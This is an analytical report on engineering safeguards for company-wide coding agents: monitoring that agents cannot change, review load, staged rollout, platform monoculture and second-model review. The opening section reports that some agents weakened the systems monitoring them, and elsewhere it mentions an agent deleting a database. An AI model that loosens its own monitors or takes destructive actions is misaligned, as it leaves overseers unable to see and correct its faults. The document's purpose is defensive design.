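### Monitoring that agents can't change

If an engineer asks the shop's agent to deal with an alarm that goes off too often, the agent could satisfy the request by raising the alarm's threshold, but that would also hide the next real fault. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them.

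Release settings need the same protection. Teams at AWS write theirs as code, and many pipelines can inherit their stages and waiting times from one shared definition. This keeps the safeguards consistent, but an agent with permission to edit the definition could shorten the waits in all those pipelines with one pull request.

No coding agent should be able to take on the role that controls the alarms, release settings, logs, rate limits and stop button. Google applies this idea by having agents that act on live systems send each request to a separate control system, which runs fixed safety checks and can refuse the request or ask a person to approve it first.

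Engineers also need tools that keep working when the platform fails. In February 2017, a fault logged millions of people out of Google's services, and the teams handling it had planned to coordinate over Google's own chat and video calls. A company that uses its coding agents to investigate failures could have the same problem if the agents caused the failure.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Spotify's engineers open pull requests 76% more often than before, and Spotify acknowledges that people now have that many more to review. If total review time stayed the same, each pull request would get 43% less of it, so a 30-minute review would shrink to 17 minutes. To keep reviews at 30 minutes, Spotify would have to merge about 43% of pull requests without human review or spend 76% more time on review.

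Spotify's approach is to merge safe changes automatically and concentrate review where it matters most. This makes sense for maintenance, because a person reading the same library update for the three-hundredth time is unlikely to notice anything new. But a mistake does the most damage when the change goes to hundreds of services. Reviewers could check the instruction and its first few results, and leave the remaining copies to tests and a staged rollout.

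In its 2020 account, AWS takes a stricter approach and requires a team member to approve every change, because that is the last time a person looks at it before production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues doubt that companies can keep reading every line once the volume of code grows four- to tenfold. They expect tired reviewers to approve changes without properly checking them, and propose that people review designs and policies instead. Their prediction is reasonable, but the paper has no experiment comparing the two kinds of review.

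Giving reviewers more time would only partly help them catch repeated faults. In the shop, four reviewers would each see one piece of retry code and would each have to notice that a check was missing. None would see that the agent had left out the same check in three other places.

### Which practices have measured results?

Automatic rollback is one of the best-supported methods. Slack found that its own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, and in 2023 it started a programme to make releases safer. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact from such incidents had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, with a sharp drop after Slack introduced automatic rollback. Measuring from the worst quarter exaggerates the improvement, and Slack's many other projects at the time may have contributed to it. The fall was still large, and Slack did not deliberately slow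 its releases to achieve it.

Evidence for small first stages is weaker. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that these stages can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. CloudKitchens, a food-delivery kitchen company, starts more than 80% of its service releases this way, and *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, credits the practice with significant gains in reliability. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison.

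In a controlled test at Google, giving engineers an AI-written guess at an incident's cause shortened the average time to bring incidents under control by 10%. Google reports a reduction of about 44% for incidents that its AI-built investigation dashboards support. Davidovič's earlier work at Google is a reason to treat such averages with caution. In the simple loss formula, cutting the hours by 44% reduces the loss by 44%, while catching a fault when it has reached 2 services instead of 100 reduces it by 98%.

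The case for cells rests mostly on their design. The calculated benefit follows if the cells really are separate, which has to be checked in each system. The case for labels, searches for copies, limits on how fast agents can make changes, and stop buttons rests on engineering judgement and lessons from particular outages. A company could test several of these measures at once by planting a harmless fault in a few services and timing how long its engineers take to find every copy.

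## Is one central platform riskier than several?

Several of these measures need someone who can see what every agent is doing. If each team runs its own agents, the company can't stage a change across services, search for copies of a fault or stop all the agents at once. But a system that gives the company this view is also another dependency that its services share.

### The case for one platform

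The realistic alternative to one central platform is often dozens of unmanaged coding agents. Without the platform, engineers would probably still run agents on their own laptops with whatever credentials they had, and the company might have no record of what those agents did.

According to Linear, Ramp's central team sets the limits on agents' access, and other teams build their own automations within those limits. A finance team that wants an agent to sort invoices doesn't have to design the agent's permissions, so it is less likely to give the agent an administrator's role just to get it working. The central team can also correct a bad permission once for everyone. Linear's account is a customer story and doesn't compare incidents before and after the arrangement.

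Spotify reports that its coding agents perform worse in fragmented codebases, which it attributes to the lack of consistent code for the model to refer to. Its automated style checks also flag patterns the company discourages as soon as an agent uses them. Spotify gives no figures, and its finding supports uniform code more than a single agent, because several different agents could work on the same code and get the same feedback.

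Uniform code also has a drawback, because agents copy its faults. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in codebases that differed only in whether similar existing code was secure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was about 35 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. The drop was only about 3 points when the insecure code belonged to neighbouring programs that the agent didn't need for its task. Secure neighbouring programs improved the results. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. A company that standardises its code therefore needs to be sure its standard examples are good.

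### The case for several

Security specialists had a similar argument in 2003 about Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned of cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks the next. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same weaknesses.

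Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against a flaw they share with the originals. Only different kinds of computer protect against a shared flaw, so they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. The trade association that published their report had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, so it was not a neutral party.

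The point about spares applies directly to a backup service that the same coding agent wrote, although the agent's faulty code doesn't infect other services the way a worm does.

One reply to the case for diversity was that it is expensive. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith points out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of one type. But the comparison makes coding agents seem better tested than they are, because an aircraft goes through years of certification before an airline can fly it, and a new model version doesn't.

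Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report, but his *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) lists three flaws in its argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems takes more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems are hardly more diverse than one, and an attacker can choose the weaker. Schneier still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought it more important to protect existing systems.

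The most useful reply for coding agents distinguishes between types of attack. It comes from a 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports its findings:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a system. A single standard setup helps, because experts can prepare it carefully.
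- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A single standard setup makes these worse, because one flaw works everywhere.
- Trust attacks use one captured machine against others that trust it. Diversity makes these easier, because the attacker has more kinds of weakness to choose from.

The workshop recommended going ahead with the standard desktop because its participants believed configuration attacks were the most common. The known incidents with coding agents also suggest that configuration is the more common problem. The role Kiro used and the tokens at PocketOS and Amazon Q were all configuration mistakes, and no public case shows one agent's coding fault bringing down many services.

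The workshop also recommended adding artificial diversity. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that took over one computer would often only crash another. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced such changes that year. Artificial diversity gives a company some of the benefit of using several products while it manages only one. Coding agents have no proven equivalent, since asking a model for an unconventional solution barely affected how often its failures overlapped.

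### How a more accurate tool can make results worse

The argument over Windows was about the effects of attacks and flaws. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that sharing a tool can also reduce quality in normal use, even if the tool is more accurate than what each user had before.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

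Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures come from a ranking model in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a list 2 times less likely for the evaluator and 2.2 times less likely for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
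|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Both then end up with 6.19, down from 6.21.

The result depends on two conditions. The first concerns two independent rankings, π and σ, that are equally accurate but disagree about who comes first. In that case, the first choice in π must be better on average than the second choice in π:

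**E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0**

A firm that chooses second from a shared list always gets the second option on it. If the firm uses its own list, it gets that list's top option whenever the two lists disagree about first place. The firm is therefore better off with its own list if both are equally accurate.

The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the best candidate is then more likely to still be available.

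The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm prefers its own evaluator, because of the first condition. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually prefers the algorithm too, so there must be a point in between where it is indifferent. At that point:

**total with the algorithm = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = total with evaluators**

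U_H is the average value the first firm to choose gets with its own evaluator. U_AH and U_HH are what the second firm gets with its own evaluator when the first firm used the algorithm (U_AH) or an evaluator (U_HH). The inequality is the second condition. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but their combined value is lower than if both used evaluators.

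The loss can be small, about 0.2% in the three-candidate example and 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. It disappears once the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, and with some patterns of error, sharing it makes no difference or even helps. But if bad hires can cost a firm more than they produce, the loss can be large enough to make the total negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

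### How much of this applies to software?

In the hiring example, the second firm does worse because the first has already hired the top-ranked candidate. Most code can be reused, so checkout and gift cards can both use the same good retry code. In ordinary coding work, a more accurate shared agent therefore raises average quality. The case against it has to rest on large joint failures, which Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out.

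The result does apply when a company needs a second answer because the first was wrong or incomplete. If an agent's first diagnosis of an outage fails, its second guess may be worse than another model's first guess. Similarly, a second code review is useful only for what the first review missed.

The conflict between individual and shared interests also applies to coding agents. The team that runs gift cards will choose the agent that works best for gift cards, and has no reason to care that checkout uses the same one. If loss grows faster than the number of failed services, every team can make a sensible choice for itself and still leave the company worse off. Someone responsible for all the services would have to decide how much diversity to pay for, so even a company that wants several agents has a reason to have a central team.

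### Are two platforms really independent?

Suppose the clothing shop divides its 40 services between two platforms that run the same model. Cuadron and Gupta tested four models with three other harnesses and found that the models completed no more chains of requests than before and failed at largely the same requests. The second platform's harness is therefore unlikely to prevent repeated coding faults. It could still affect reckless actions, which depended heavily on the product in tests by Qu and colleagues.

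Different models are somewhat more independent, but they may be harder for a company to get than it expects. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 214.1 million commits (saved changes) and pull requests on public GitHub attributable to a coding agent. Claude Code accounted for 83% of them, and the top three agents together for 94%.

These percentages are a poor measure of market share. Amplifying can count only work that carries an agent's mark, so it misses private code and most work that engineers do with an agent inside an editor. It also adds commits and pull requests together, although Claude Code has about 42 commits for every pull request it opens and GitHub's Copilot has about two. Among pull requests that agents opened themselves, OpenAI's Codex leads with about 38% and Claude Code has about 32%.

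The count also covers products, not the models they run. PocketOS used Cursor, for example, but the model that deleted its database was Claude. A company that buys two agents to spread its risk would need to check which model each one runs.

### Can a company guard several platforms as well as one?

Cowan (2003) argues in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* that using two different systems about doubles an attacker's work, but also the defender's work of running them. Variety is more useful against random faults, which don't adapt to it.

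Suppose a single platform has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, an intruder damages all 40 services, and loss grows with the square of the number of services damaged. The expected loss is then 2% of 40², or 32 units a year.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| One platform, 2% chance of a break-in | 32 |
| Two platforms, 2% each, each reaching 20 services | 16 |
| Two platforms, 4% each, each reaching 20 services | 33 |
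| Two platforms, 2% each, but an intruder in one can reach all 40 services | 63 |

Splitting the platform in two halves the expected loss if the company protects each half as well as it protected the whole. If divided attention doubles the chance of a break-in on each platform, the benefit disappears. If access to one platform gives access to the other, splitting only adds a second way in for an intruder. Where loss is proportional to the number of services, splitting doesn't reduce the expected loss even in the best case.

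The number of platforms matters less than whether a break-in stays in one part of the company. The shop could get the same halving by running one agent product with two separate sets of credentials, provided no part of the product can access both.

### Testing a mixed design

A company could centralize some parts of its agent platform and separate others. For example, a company with forty services might divide them into four groups of ten, each with its own credentials and machines for running agents. One central team would set the rules and collect the logs, and a different model from the one that wrote the code would review it.

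If each group has a 2% chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls from 32 units to about 8 for all four groups together. But if the central policy service can open every group and has even a 0.5% chance of a break-in, it adds another 8 units. If the service's chance of a break-in is above about 1.5%, the mixed design is no better than the single platform. Schneider warns of the same problem with software that runs many virtual servers on one machine, since whoever takes over that software controls all of them.

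Geer and colleagues considered unique, valuable targets easier to defend than millions of ordinary computers, because a defender knows where to concentrate people and money. The shop could also make the target less valuable by letting the central service block agents and narrow their permissions, but not issue credentials or widen permissions. An intruder in the central service could then stop all the agents' work but couldn't use the agents to change 40 services. A mistaken rule would still reach every group at once, so the shop would need to roll out new rules in stages.

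| Element | Risk it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central policy and logs | Forgotten or overly broad permissions, and slow searches for copies of a fault | A permanent team, and one system that needs very good protection |
| Separate credentials and machines for each group | Spreading faults and attacks, which can directly change 10 services instead of 40 | Four setups to maintain, any of which could contain a mistake |
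| A different model for review | Some repeated faults | Money, delay, false alarms and a second supplier to check |

Separate groups also slow company-wide changes. One engineer could no longer run something like Spotify's Java migration under a single credential, and would have to go through the groups in turn. That is inconvenient, but it also stages the rollout by default.

Separating the four groups does not prevent repeated faults if they all use the same model, so protection against those faults depends on review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's point that a second opinion is worth more if it is independent.

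However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, not significantly less than the mixed pair's 56.7%, so GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. That pair was one of the best pairings of runs, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%. On the ten programs alone, a single Claude review scored slightly higher than a single GPT-5.4 review on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

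Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Using a different model to review code is therefore the weakest part of the mixed design, and a company should test that model on faults its own agent has made before relying on it.

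Adding a second model may not be the cheapest way to improve the code either. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions raised the cost per problem from 19 to 44 cents and the time from 39 to 112 seconds. Claude working alone cost 23 cents, took 86 seconds and solved slightly more problems. A company could reasonably decide to use the best model for everything. It would then have fewer faults, but the remaining ones would be more likely to appear in several services.
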